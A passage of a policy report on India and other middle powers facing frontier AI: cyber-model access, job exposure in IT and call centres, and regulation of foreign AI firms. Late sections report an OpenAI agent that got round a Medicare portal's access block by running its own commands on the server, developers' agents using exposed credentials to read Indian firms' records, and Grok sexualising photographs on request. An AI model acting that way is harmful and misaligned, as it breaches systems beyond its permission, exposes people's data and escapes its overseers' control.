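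The same attacks also show the downside of openness. At least one of the tools was open-source, and criminals could download it as easily as a bank could. Prakash would presumably reply that criminals will get such tools anyway, and that CERT-In can study a public tool and write rules to detect it. That seems right for tools already in circulation, but it is a weaker reason to publish a model much better than any that criminals have.

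The first step of the argument is the weakest. It is easier to confirm a flaw that someone else has announced than to find it among millions of lines of code. Prakash also cites the $100 million that Anthropic set aside as evidence that Mythos is expensive, but that money was mostly usage credits for partners, and the whole series of OpenBSD scans cost $20,000. The comparison with GPT-2, which OpenAI at first held back in 2019 as too dangerous, doesn't fit well either, because GPT-2's dangers were mostly hypothetical, while Mythos Preview had already found flaws that companies confirmed and patched.

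CERT-In had no choice but to follow much of Prakash's advice, and it then added Mythos on a small scale. That combination makes sense because open models can do the daily scanning, which would continue if Washington cut off access again, and Mythos, the stronger model, can check the most important code for anything they missed.

### Alignment or coordination

Other governments were in a similar position. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access and published its tests in April. By early June, the European Union had an offer from Anthropic, and OpenAI had decided to open its own cyber model to the European Commission. Nine days before the US order, the London think tank Chatham House wrote *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) for middle powers. The paper sets out two ways to respond.

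A country that chooses alignment moves closer to the United States or China. It might offer a company public data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access to the company's models. This can bring benefits, and Chatham House accepts that the next model like Mythos is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China. But it warns that alignment doesn't guarantee access in a crisis.

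Countries that choose coordination would share warnings and send each other emergency help through the existing network of national AI institutes. They would bargain with AI companies as a bloc, since the companies want customers' trust and want to avoid a global breakdown. They would also keep private channels open between governments for emergencies, perhaps through Switzerland, Singapore or Britain.

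India mostly chose to align with the United States. It had joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance in February, its foreign ministry negotiated directly with Washington, and one official told Roy and colleagues that closer cooperation with the United States was key to protecting sensitive networks. The American ambassador called India a "trusted partner". But when the US government began restoring access after the June order, it started with American organisations. Alignment did eventually get India the model, but CERT-In's access was confirmed only in November, about seven months after India began asking.

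Coordination has been tested less. The EU's offer suggests that negotiating as a bloc can work, but the EU is also a rich market with its own AI law, and a group of poorer countries would have less to bargain with. No bloc could have overruled the Commerce Department on 12 June, but coordination would have helped more in the aftermath. For example, if South Korea's banks and regulators had shared the technical traces of ARTEX as soon as it appeared in late September, Indian lenders could have been looking for it in October.

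India can pursue both approaches, asking the US for access to Mythos while trading warnings with South Korea and Kenya. Pradhan also suggests that Indian IT companies already working for Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Google could pass on what those partners learn about shared software. The partners would probably keep their most valuable findings confidential, though.

### Countries with no access

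There is very little public evidence of what governments in poorer countries did without Mythos. Chatham House wrote in early June that most of the world was excluded. Anthropic didn't name the 15 or more countries in its expansion, so a few poorer ones may have been among them.

Anthropic's description of its partners suggests why small countries would struggle to become partners themselves. It estimates that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by that measure is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a scarce model. But Ghana has only about 35 million people, so even an attack that stopped every payment in the country would fall well short of that number. A Ghanaian family that couldn't buy food would suffer just as much as a family in a larger country, and their government would have less money to repair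 the damage.

A ministry in such a country can still install the updates that Glasswing partners produce for widely used software, which costs little but requires somebody to keep a list of the software the ministry runs. It can also replace software that no longer gets updates. Just Security expects many schools, hospitals and utilities to move to cloud services run by large companies that have early access to the best models. That would probably make them safer from criminals but more dependent on those companies.

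Countries could also use open-weight models to search custom software for flaws, but a country with five security specialists may gain more from having them install patches. India could help by sharing CERT-In's detection rules and the methods it developed in its war room. It could help more directly through Finacle, Infosys's banking software. When Infosys fixes a flaw in Finacle, banks abroad that use it can be protected too, provided they have someone to install the patch before an attacker works out what changed.

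## Whose jobs and incomes are at risk?

The Indian IT companies Infosys and TCS want to use the best AI models to find flaws in their software, but those models could also do some of the work that foreign clients pay the companies to do. Most people in poorer countries have jobs that a chatbot can't do, such as growing vegetables or driving a rickshaw. Economists therefore disagree about whether AI threatens incomes more in rich countries or in countries like India.

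### Scoring jobs task by task

In labour economics, a job's exposure to AI means how much of its work AI could do or help with. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, estimated it for 135 countries, using an index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, and the Polish research institute NASK. The method has four steps:

1. Divide each occupation into tasks. The index uses nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations.
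2. Score each task by how feasible it would be for generative AI to do it. The scores draw on a survey of 1,640 workers, experts' checks and an AI model's predictions.
3. Calculate the average score for each occupation and how much the scores vary between its tasks.
4. Use labour surveys to count the people in each occupation in each country. Where a survey lacks detail, borrow scores from a similar country.

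Suppose a claims clerk has four tasks that score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, while a lift technician's score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The clerk's scores average 0.65 and barely vary, so AI could automate most of the job. The technician's scores average only 0.35 and vary a lot. In this second case, which economists call augmentation, AI might write the technician's reports, but somebody still has to climb into the lift shaft.

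The newest headline figures come from the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). IMF head Georgieva summarised the IMF's earlier estimates, which use a different measure, in the blog post *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024).

| Share of jobs | High-income | Middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
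| Exposed, IMF, 2024 | 60% | 40% | 26% |
| Exposed, ILO, 2025 | 34% | 25% (upper), 20% (lower) | 11% |
| At risk of automation, World Bank, 2026 | 14.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Could gain from augmentation, World Bank, 2026 | 18.7% | 16.2% | 16.2% |

The IMF groups countries into advanced economies, emerging markets and low-income countries, while the World Bank gives one figure for all low- and middle-income countries. India is a lower-middle-income country.

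All these estimates put poorer countries at less risk, but they differ widely on how much less. The IMF (2024) put 24% of jobs in emerging markets in its more worrying category, where AI could do much of the work and is less likely to complement the worker. That is more than five times the World Bank's 4.5%. The World Bank's figures are based on the ILO index, so their agreement with the ILO's isn't independent confirmation.

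Exposure isn't the same as loss. A company may not adopt a tool that could do the work, and AI can create new tasks. Cheaper work can also attract more customers. The number of jobs depends on two quantities:

jobs = amount of work customers want ÷ amount of work each person does

If AI lets each programmer do 20% more and clients want 20% more software, nobody has to lose a job.

### Safer, or losing the way up?

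The optimistic prediction is that poorer countries are safer because fewer of their people do office work. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* makes this case using data on 25 countries with 3.5 billion people. Early evidence fits the prediction. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a study of 84 economies found that after ChatGPT's release, online job advertisements for roles that AI can easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries. In the other countries, the fall was small and could have been due to chance.

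The pessimistic prediction is about the quality of jobs rather than their number. Gmyrek and colleagues point out that office jobs make up a disproportionate share of the good jobs in poorer countries. Clerical work once helped many people in today's rich countries, especially women, move into better jobs, and AI could close that route before poorer countries have used it. According to the World Bank, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of Kenya's jobs but 19% of its growth between 2006 and 2019.

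Unequal internet access makes the imbalance worse. Even in low-income countries, most people in jobs that AI could automate are already online. But in the countries studied, people without internet access hold about 67 million of the 442 million jobs that could gain from AI. In Guinea-Bissau, only 4.3% of shop assistants are online, compared with nearly all in Poland. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that the disruption may arrive before the benefits.

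Standard estimates may exaggerate the danger to jobs in poorer countries. Skills surveys from 46 countries show that people in poorer countries do less analytical work than people with the same job title in richer ones. An accounts clerk in a small Ghanaian town may spend more of the day than a clerk in a richer country handling paper files and visitors, which a chatbot can't do.

That reassurance probably doesn't extend to exported work. A programmer in Bengaluru who maintains an American bank's software does much the same tasks as a programmer in New York. Slow adoption of AI in India doesn't protect that job, because the bank can adopt AI in New York. A country's main service exporters can therefore be in danger even when the national average risk looks low.

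### India's IT companies in 2026

India's largest IT companies grew slightly in the quarter ending in September 2026. The table combines figures from People Matters' *Indian IT hiring in Q2*, Free Press Journal's *Indian IT Giants Add 14,000 Employees In Q2* and EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

| Company | Employees at end of September | Change since June | Graduates hired | Revenue growth since June quarter |
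|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | +4,258 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Infosys | 332,542 | +4,480 | 8,000 | 1.2% |
| Wipro | 236,328 | −6,716 | not given | 0% |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | +6,450 | 6,136 | 2.3% |

The top five IT firms, including Tech Mahindra, added 16,055 people in the six months from April, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Free Press Journal's figures for the two quarters add up to about 19,400. By either count, the firms' combined workforce grew by only about 1%. That was better than a year earlier, when a restructuring at TCS held the total down.

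These numbers rule out a collapse so far. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS has now grown for three quarters in a row. HCLTech's profit rose 11% in a quarter and the company raised its growth forecast, according to *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter, Headcount Hits Record 2.3 Lakh* (Free Press Journal, 2026). But one quarter is weak evidence, since HCLTech had cut 3,292 jobs the quarter before. Over a full year, Infosys and Wipro together added fewer than 1,400 people to a workforce of nearly 570,000.

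The absence of mass layoffs also does not mean that jobs are safe. About 13% of the four companies' staff resign each year, so the companies could shrink by tens of thousands of employees by not replacing them. At Infosys the resignation rate fell from 14.3% to 12.7% in a year, perhaps because employees had fewer job offers elsewhere.

#### Who is getting hired

Many economists expect AI to hurt entry-level workers first. In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) link the spread of AI skills to lower employment in the jobs AI is most likely to replace, and warn that this is a problem for young people.

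The Indian companies' latest figures don't fit that pattern. TCS, Infosys and HCLTech hired about 24,100 graduates during the quarter, but their combined workforce grew by only about 15,200. Excluding those hires, their workforce shrank by roughly 9,000, although some of those who left may also have been recent graduates. At TCS, spending on employees fell by 0.6% while headcount rose by 0.7%.

One explanation is that the companies are replacing experienced people with cheaper beginners who use AI. They may also have been rebuilding their graduate intake after a poor year, or cutting costs because clients were spending less. HCLTech's intake rose from 1,056 in one quarter to 6,136 in the next, so much of the increase may be due to timing. Only about 15% of those graduates joined its category for specialised AI and client-facing engineers.

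#### What revenue reveals about prices

If AI lets each employee do more work and prices hold, revenue per employee should rise. Between June and September, revenue per employee fell slightly at TCS, Infosys and HCLTech because each company's headcount grew faster than its revenue. It rose at Wipro only because Wipro cut staff while revenue stayed flat.

AI could still have had an effect. New graduates bring in little revenue while they train. Employees could also be doing more work while clients pay less for it, which would leave revenue per employee unchanged. That would fit what the IT analyst Achyuta Ghosh said in September, that clients already expect faster and cheaper work. Revenue figures alone can't test this explanation, because they don't separate the price of work from the amount done.

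TCS says its AI work now brings in $3.1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of its revenue. But companies define AI revenue differently, and some of this work may have replaced older work for the same clients. TCS also signed contracts worth $9.6 billion in the quarter, so foreign clients were still hiring it.

#### AI or weak demand?

Business Standard's experts blame both weak demand and changes in roles caused by AI. A general fall in clients' budgets should reduce hiring for many kinds of work, whereas AI should reduce it most for tasks that models do well.

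The World Bank studied job advertisements from about 196,000 South Asian firms before and after ChatGPT's release. Advertisements fell by 1.6% more in work with high exposure to AI than in work with low exposure. Monthly advertisements for the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily replace fell by about 20%. The effect was larger at branches of multinationals and firms with foreign customers than at purely local firms, as the pessimistic prediction implies.

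The job advertisements are the best available evidence that AI has reduced hiring in the region's export industries, but a slump in technology spending would also have hit software jobs and exporters hardest. Technology companies around the world had hired heavily during the pandemic, and many were cutting back when ChatGPT appeared. The advertisements also end in early 2025, so they can't explain what happened at Infosys in 2026.

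### Call centres in the Philippines

Outsourced office services employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, many of them answering calls for foreign banks and shops. Some now work with software that listens to a call and suggests replies. In a trial the World Bank cites, customer service agents with such an assistant got 15% more done. If all 1.3 million Filipino workers became that much more productive and clients wanted no more work than before, the industry would need:

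1.3 million ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.13 million people

About 170,000 jobs would be lost, or none if demand also grew by 15%. A voice agent that handles whole calls is a greater danger because it replaces workers instead of helping them. The main protection for now is that many customers still want to talk to a person.

Job losses among freelancers may be an early sign of wider losses. One large online platform reported that the jobs it sent to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. A client can stop hiring a freelance translator overnight, but a bank that has outsourced its systems to TCS usually has a contract lasting several years. The Indian companies' stable headcounts could therefore partly reflect decisions that clients made before the current models existed. Headcounts could also be stable because large contracts involve responsibility and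 knowledge of old systems that a model can't easily replace. Some studies of outsourcing as a whole find that AI increases it by making foreign workers more productive, while others find no effect.

Filipino call-centre workers probably have less room to adapt than Indian programmers. An IT company can move into installing and supervising AI for its existing clients, as TCS is trying to do. A call centre has fewer related services to offer, though it can specialise in complaints and other calls that software handles badly.

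### Following the money out of Bengaluru

In *AI and the Global South*, a South Centre paper, Danish (2026) warns that developing countries could remain a source of data and cheap labour while the financial returns from AI go elsewhere. A hypothetical contract shows how this could happen even if no one in India used AI badly.

Suppose a New York bank pays an Indian company $400,000 a year for the work of ten programmers. Each earns $20,000, and the company spends another $100,000 on offices and managers in India. India taxes wages at 10% and profits at 25%. In a second case, AI tools costing $500 a month per programmer let five programmers do the same work, and the company cuts its price by 40% because competitors offer the bank a similar service. In a third case, the bank cancels the contract and does the work itself with a model that costs $60,000 a year.

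| Per year | Ten programmers | Five programmers with AI | Bank uses AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank pays the Indian company | $400,000 | $240,000 | $0 |
| Wages in India | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Other costs in India | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| AI company's fee | $0 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Indian company's profit | $100,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Indian tax on wages and profit | $45,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
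| Bank's saving | – | $160,000 | $340,000 |

In the second case, India keeps $210,000 instead of $400,000. Of the $190,000 difference, the bank saves $160,000 and the AI company receives $30,000. The bank, as the client, therefore gains the most, at least while competition keeps AI subscriptions cheap. If one AI company became hard to replace, it could raise its fee and take some of the bank's savings or more of India's remaining income.

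The result depends heavily on the price cut. If the Indian company could still charge $400,000, its profit would rise to $220,000 and Indian tax to $65,000, and the government could afford to help the five people who had lost their jobs. With these numbers, a price cut of more than 20% would leave the government with less tax than before. Infosys kept its operating margin at 21% in the September quarter, which gives no sign that the company is keeping large gains from AI.

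Halving the staff is also a strong assumption. In a 2023 trial, programmers with an AI assistant took 56% less time on a set task, but maintaining a bank's software also involves meetings, testing and decisions. The bank might spend its savings on more software, though it would have to order twice as much for all ten programmers to keep their jobs.

### Who helps the people who lose work?

An American programmer who loses a job can claim unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks in most states. In the Philippines, the Social Security System pays half of a member's insured monthly salary for at most two months. As of 2025, India's Employees' State Insurance scheme paid half of former wages for up to 90 days, but covered only people earning up to 21,000 rupees a month. Most Indian IT staff earn too much to qualify, so they depend on savings, severance pay and their families.

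Informal workers usually have less social protection. The World Bank estimates that 1.6 billion workers in low- and middle-income countries have none. A cook or driver in Bengaluru whose customers work in IT could lose income if those customers lose work, without being counted in estimates of AI exposure. The World Bank suggests individual benefit accounts that workers keep when they change jobs. These would help someone who moves from Infosys to freelance work only if somebody keeps paying into the account.

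Retraining has a similar gap, because employers or learners pay for most mid-career training. TCS staff spent 17.1 million hours learning in the September quarter, nearly 29 hours each, but workers lose access to such courses when they leave. India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, requires employers to pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund for each worker they retrench. For a programmer on $20,000 a year, that is about $820, enough for a short course but not for several months without a salary.

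### Can India tax the gains?

The simplest way to recover lost tax is a levy on payments to foreign AI companies. India used to charge 6% on payments to foreign companies for online advertising, but abolished the levy in April 2025 while trying to ease trade tensions with the United States. In the example, a 6% levy on the $30,000 subscription would raise $1,800, far less than the $20,000 of tax India had lost. The AI company might also pass the cost on to the Indian firm, making that firm less competitive. If the New York bank buys the model directly, no payment crosses India's border, so India has nothing to tax.

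UN members are negotiating a tax convention that could give countries more power to tax services bought from abroad, though the United States has left the talks. Kenya would have a clear interest in such a rule because it buys far more AI than it sells. India would have to weigh the new tax revenue against the cost to its exporters, since other governments could also tax what their companies pay Indian IT companies such as TCS and Infosys. India earns much more from exporting IT services than it currently spends on AI subscriptions.

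A global fund like the one the South Centre proposes could compensate for contracts that disappear, because it would not depend on where a payment took place. But the countries with the largest gains would have to agree to contribute. Governments have more control over policy at home. The World Bank advises them to avoid taxes and regulations that encourage firms to replace workers with AI, for example by making it expensive to employ people. India could also tax the profits of IT companies that manage to keep their prices up, and use the money for unemployment benefits that cover their former staff.

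### Data that could settle the question

Neither prediction has had a fair test yet. The optimistic one is right about how few people in poorer countries do automatable office work today, but that says little about the industries those countries hoped to expand. Several kinds of data would help to decide between them:

- **Prices in renewed contracts.** If clients pay much less for the same work and don't order more, the losses are moving to India. If they order enough extra work to keep Indian revenue growing, cheaper services are creating demand.
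- **Hiring by task and customer.** Researchers could compare the same occupation at exporters and at firms that serve Indian customers, and then compare exporters' most and least exposed work. A fall only in exported, highly exposed work would point to AI.
- **Hiring when budgets recover.** Jobs lost to weak demand should return when American and European clients spend more. If spending recovers for several quarters and hiring doesn't, AI becomes a much better explanation.
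- **Payments across borders.** India's central bank could report payments for foreign AI services separately, beside earnings from software exports. Clients' spending on AI would also have to be included, because the biggest losses might never appear in India's accounts.
- **What happens to people.** Tax and pension records could show whether programmers and call-centre workers who leave find work at similar pay, and whether each new group of graduates starts on lower wages than the last.

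These records need to continue for years because the share of jobs exposed to AI may grow. The World Bank projects that if AI improves moderately, the share in low- and middle-income countries will reach about 25% by 2035. If AI also learns to do routine manual work, the share could exceed 50% and include the jobs of farm workers and machine operators.

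## Can a country without a frontier lab hold the firms to account?

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women into sexual images. Indian and Indonesian officials couldn't inspect the model or change its training, but they could threaten to cut off its access to users in their countries, and they soon won concessions. In October, CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, disclosed that foreign developers' AI agents had entered Indian organisations' systems. Blocking a product wouldn't have stopped those agents, because they weren't serving Indian users. CERT-In knew about them only because the developers had chosen to report them.

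A government without a frontier lab has to regulate a company through whatever falls under its jurisdiction. That may be the company's users, local staff, business customers or revenue.

### The laws India already had

MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, though ETV Bharat's *TRAI Proposes Draft AI Guidelines For India's Telecom Sector* (2026) dates them to February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. The ministry advised against a separate AI law for the time being and relied on existing statutes and voluntary measures. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". A year later India still had no AI law. It used the Information Technology Act of 2000, the data protection act of 2023, and consumer and criminal law, according to Hindustan Times' *Telecom regulatory body wants companies to report serious AI failures*.

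India's quickest way to put pressure on a foreign platform is through section 79 of the IT Act, known as the safe harbour. Under this section, a platform such as X isn't liable for its users' posts as long as it meets certain duties, including removing unlawful posts when the authorities order it to. If it loses that protection, a court can hold it responsible for its users' posts. Large social platforms must also employ a compliance officer who lives in India and whom the government can summon.

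A company that only sells a model may have no safe harbour to lose, because when a chatbot writes a defamatory paragraph, no other user has posted it. The victim can still sue for defamation, but has to persuade a court that the developer is responsible for the chatbot's output.

### What governments got from Grok

MeitY wrote to X, the social network that hosts Grok, on 2 January. The ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done, according to ABP Live's *X Blocks 3,500 Posts, Takes Down 600 Accounts Over Grok Obscene Content*. It wanted X to remove the images, punish the users and review how Grok processes prompts and handles pictures. X got an extension to 7 January, then sent an answer that mostly repeated its existing policies, and the ministry asked for specifics. Hindustan Times' *X acts on obscene Grok content after govt notice* reports that officials also intended to treat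 Grok as a content creator, not just a platform tool, which could deny X safe harbour for images Grok generates.

Indonesia went further and became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia and the Philippines followed.

| Country | What the government did | What X or xAI did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| India | Threatened the safe harbour and demanded a technical review | Removed about 3,500 items and over 600 accounts; promised to follow Indian law |
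| Indonesia | Blocked Grok for three weeks | Gave a written commitment and restricted some features |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok temporarily | Promised extra preventive and security measures |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok temporarily | Promised a local version with no pornographic content |

Indonesia kept the most control afterwards. Its officials said they would test X's measures themselves and suspend Grok again if they found violations, according to The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision*. The 3,500 deletions in India are easier to count but less useful, because Grok could make new images. Neither X nor the ministry gave Hindustan Times details of what X had removed and when, and there is no public record of the technical review.

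X limited image generation to paying subscribers, then stopped Grok from putting sexualised images in public posts and added restrictions in places "where such content is illegal". NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the changes by asking Grok to sexualise clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, the fall could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts, so a developer can evidently prevent this.

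The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their results don't measure what Grok did for a user in Jakarta. But they show a weakness in restrictions that vary by country, because a man in Texas could still use Grok to sexualise a photograph of a woman in Chennai, and the picture could reach her family within minutes.

In June, the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The earlier improvements also can't be credited to the Asian governments alone, since the European Union and Britain were investigating Grok in the same weeks. Market power got a fast response on publicly visible images but had much less effect on what the model would make in private.

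Blocking also cuts off lawful users, and determined users can get round it. A government can't block an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The threat of blocking is most credible when users have alternatives. Indonesians who lost Grok could use ChatGPT, but a country whose clinics relied on one model for their records would find it much harder to block that model.

### Three hours to remove a deepfake

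In February 2026, the Indian government amended its IT rules to require labels on AI-generated media. Platforms must also remove AI-generated content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The previous limit was 36 hours. The shorter limit could mean that thousands fewer people see a pornographic deepfake of a woman before the platform removes it.

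The removal rule applies to the platform that spreads a deepfake, so it has no effect on somebody who makes one with an open-weight model on a laptop and sends it directly to a victim's employer.

The rule also gives officials a great deal of power over speech. *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026) reports that government departments asked platforms to remove 244,000 items between March and July, with state governments making 82% of the requests. *Blocked, never told why* (Surya and Usmani) reports that Meta alone restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, compared with 28,000 a year earlier. Neither count separates deepfakes from satire or political criticism, so they don't show how many people the rule has protected. Meta's count also starts in January, before the rule took effect.

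A platform with three hours to decide has good reason to delete first, because it could lose its safe harbour by leaving an unlawful post up but risks very little by removing a lawful one. Users who don't know why a post disappeared are in much the same position as the Hyderabad families who lost their ration cards without notice. A removal rule could reduce this danger by requiring the platform to inform the user and an independent body to hear appeals.

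### Reaching the model through the bank

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, doesn't license OpenAI or Anthropic, but it does license banks that use their models. Viswanathan and Wadehra, partners at the Indian law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, explain how its outsourcing rules apply:

1. A bank connects its software to a model on the developer's servers, often through a product that another company has built on top of the model.
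2. If the model helps with work such as credit decisions, fraud detection or complaints, the lawyers consider the arrangement outsourcing. If the bank relies on it heavily, it may count as "material outsourcing", which the board must review every six months.
3. The bank must assess whether it could leave the supplier, what could go wrong in the supplier's country, and how far it and the financial system depend on one company.
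4. It must plan for a loss of service, either by finding another supplier or by doing the work itself.

A bank that ignores these duties risks trouble with its regulator, so it has a reason to negotiate terms with the developer and to go elsewhere if the developer refuses.

The RBI can influence a developer only through the terms that a bank can get into its contract. Viswanathan and Wadehra expect these contracts to excuse developers when a government orders them to cut off service, as the US government did in June. The RBI could have told an Indian bank to improve its backup plan, but it couldn't have told Anthropic to restore the service. It also can't make a developer delay a new model or take responsibility for harm the model does to people who aren't the bank's customers.

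Risk can also build up across banks even when each one follows the rules. Suppose ten banks use Anthropic's model and name OpenAI's as their backup. Each plan looks sound, but one American order covering both companies would leave all ten without a frontier model. The two lawyers want the RBI to track this dependence across the whole sector.

They also suggest requiring banks to use models that run on computers in India. They think running frontier models locally would cost too much, so the rule would in practice push banks towards smaller or open-weight models. Those could suit sorting complaints, but would be less suitable for detecting fraud if the criminals had a better model. A Business Standard column proposes an Indian institution to evaluate frontier models, similar to Britain's AI Security Institute, which would help banks that can't test the models themselves.

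#### Telecom companies and investment advisers

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) proposed a stricter version of this approach on 30 October 2026. Its draft guidelines would make telecom companies accountable for the results of every AI system they use, including any they buy. Each company would keep an inventory of its AI systems, sort them by risk and report serious failures to TRAI. The companies' contracts with suppliers would have to include audit and inspection rights, according to Financial Express' *TRAI proposes board-level AI oversight for telcos*.

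The draft isn't binding. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* points out that it doesn't yet define a "critical" or "high-severity" incident or set reporting deadlines. TRAI took comments until 27 November. TRAI had also recommended an independent AI regulator in 2023, but the government never acted on that recommendation.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, already requires investment advisers to tell clients how far they use AI, and holds advisers responsible for the resulting advice. A client who loses money through bad AI advice can therefore complain about the Indian adviser without having to pursue a foreign AI developer.

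The local company bears the cost unless it can pass some of it on. A company as large as Jio might persuade a foreign developer to accept an inspection. A small internet provider would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms or do without. Sagar Vishnoi, an AI adviser quoted in NDTV's *AI Consultation Paper*, wants developers to share liability with small businesses that license their models, because the developer controls how the system works.

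#### The government as a customer

Governments also buy AI, and can set conditions when they do. On 8 October, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government would choose a panel of approved AI companies and let only those bid for departments' contracts. The government could limit the panel to companies that agree to report incidents promptly, have their models tested in Indian languages and give notice before changing or withdrawing a model. Vaishnaw didn't announce any such conditions.

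A government has the most bargaining power over a software supplier before it signs the contract. Telangana might have been able to release the source code of its welfare software under a different contract. But a purchase contract protects only people who deal with the government's own systems. A small country also offers a foreign developer little revenue, so it may do better to buy jointly with its neighbours under one set of terms.

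### Who has to tell a foreign government?

None of these levers would have given Australia earlier warning of the 19 June 2026 breach at Medicare, its public health insurer. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. When Medicare's statistics portal blocked its access to some data, the agent found a way to run its own commands on the server, then read internal files and created a small test file. The portal held no patient records, and ministers called the direct effects minor.

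Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (12 August at the latest) | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare (10 September) | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 |

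OpenAI had sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't notice it until the next afternoon. The company said it had spent the time after discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

A law that required notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the second stage from 29 days to three, and the email would have arrived 57 days after the breach instead of 83. It would not have shortened the longest delay, when OpenAI didn't yet know what its agent had done. To shorten that stage, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during internal tests. Australia itself was responsible for the last nine days.

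OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including mandatory reporting. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and create a regulator that can punish companies for reporting late or refusing independent checks of their models.

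#### The same gap in India

CERT-In's advisory of October 2026 describes similar incidents. Several AI developers told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The models used passwords and other credentials that the organisations had left exposed, and read business records containing personal data. None of the organisations had noticed, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*.

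CERT-In didn't name the developers or the victims, or reveal how many records the agents had read (Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*). There may be good reasons not to name a victim that hasn't finished its repairs. But people can't learn from the advisory whether an agent read their data.

Since 2022, CERT-In has required organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. The rule does little when the victim doesn't notice the incident and the developer that does is abroad. CERT-In has said its rules cover foreign companies serving Indian users, yet its advisory calls the developers' disclosures voluntary. Barik, in *Why India wants telecom operators to report critical AI cybersecurity incidents*, sets TRAI's proposal against the background of the CERT-In cases. The proposal would leave much of the same gap, because it places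 the reporting duty on the telecom company, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't detected.

The duty to notify affected countries should therefore fall on the developer and start when it discovers the incident. Each country also needs a monitored contact, so that warnings don't sit unread in a public mailbox. India and Australia can enforce such a duty because the large developers do business there. Malawi probably couldn't, and would depend on the developer's home country, or a large market such as the EU, to make the developer notify every affected country.

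### Making a foreign company pay

An Indian company may already have a claim if an AI agent read its records. Section 43 of the IT Act allows compensation when somebody accesses a computer without the owner's permission, and section 75 extends the Act to people abroad if the computer is in India. The company doesn't have to prove bad intent, though a prosecutor would, because section 66 makes such access a crime only if it was dishonest or fraudulent. It is uncertain whether a court would treat an agent's unplanned intrusion as an act of its developer.

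Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who studies existential risk at Cambridge, says in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) that governments should consider enforcing existing computer intrusion laws before writing new ones. That is sensible advice for compensation claims like those under section 43, but it is harder to follow in criminal cases, where the main difficulty is the intent behind an agent's actions.

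Australia is considering an offence that would avoid this problem. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a "failure to prevent" crime. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Courts would need a standard for "reasonable steps", and CERT-In's advisory offers a starting point. It recommends that developers block test agents from every network connection the task doesn't strictly need, and enforce this in the network itself rather than by instructing the model.

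Lawsuits are also slow, and the moderators suing Meta in Kenya are still waiting for a judgment on their claims. A plaintiff who wins damages in a foreign court may then have to ask a court in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, to enforce the judgment. But California's statute on foreign money judgments doesn't cover fines, so a regulator's penalty mainly puts at risk whatever money and staff the company has in the regulator's own country.

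Liability can still be expensive when there are many claims at once. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

### Rules from Seoul, Abuja and Brussels

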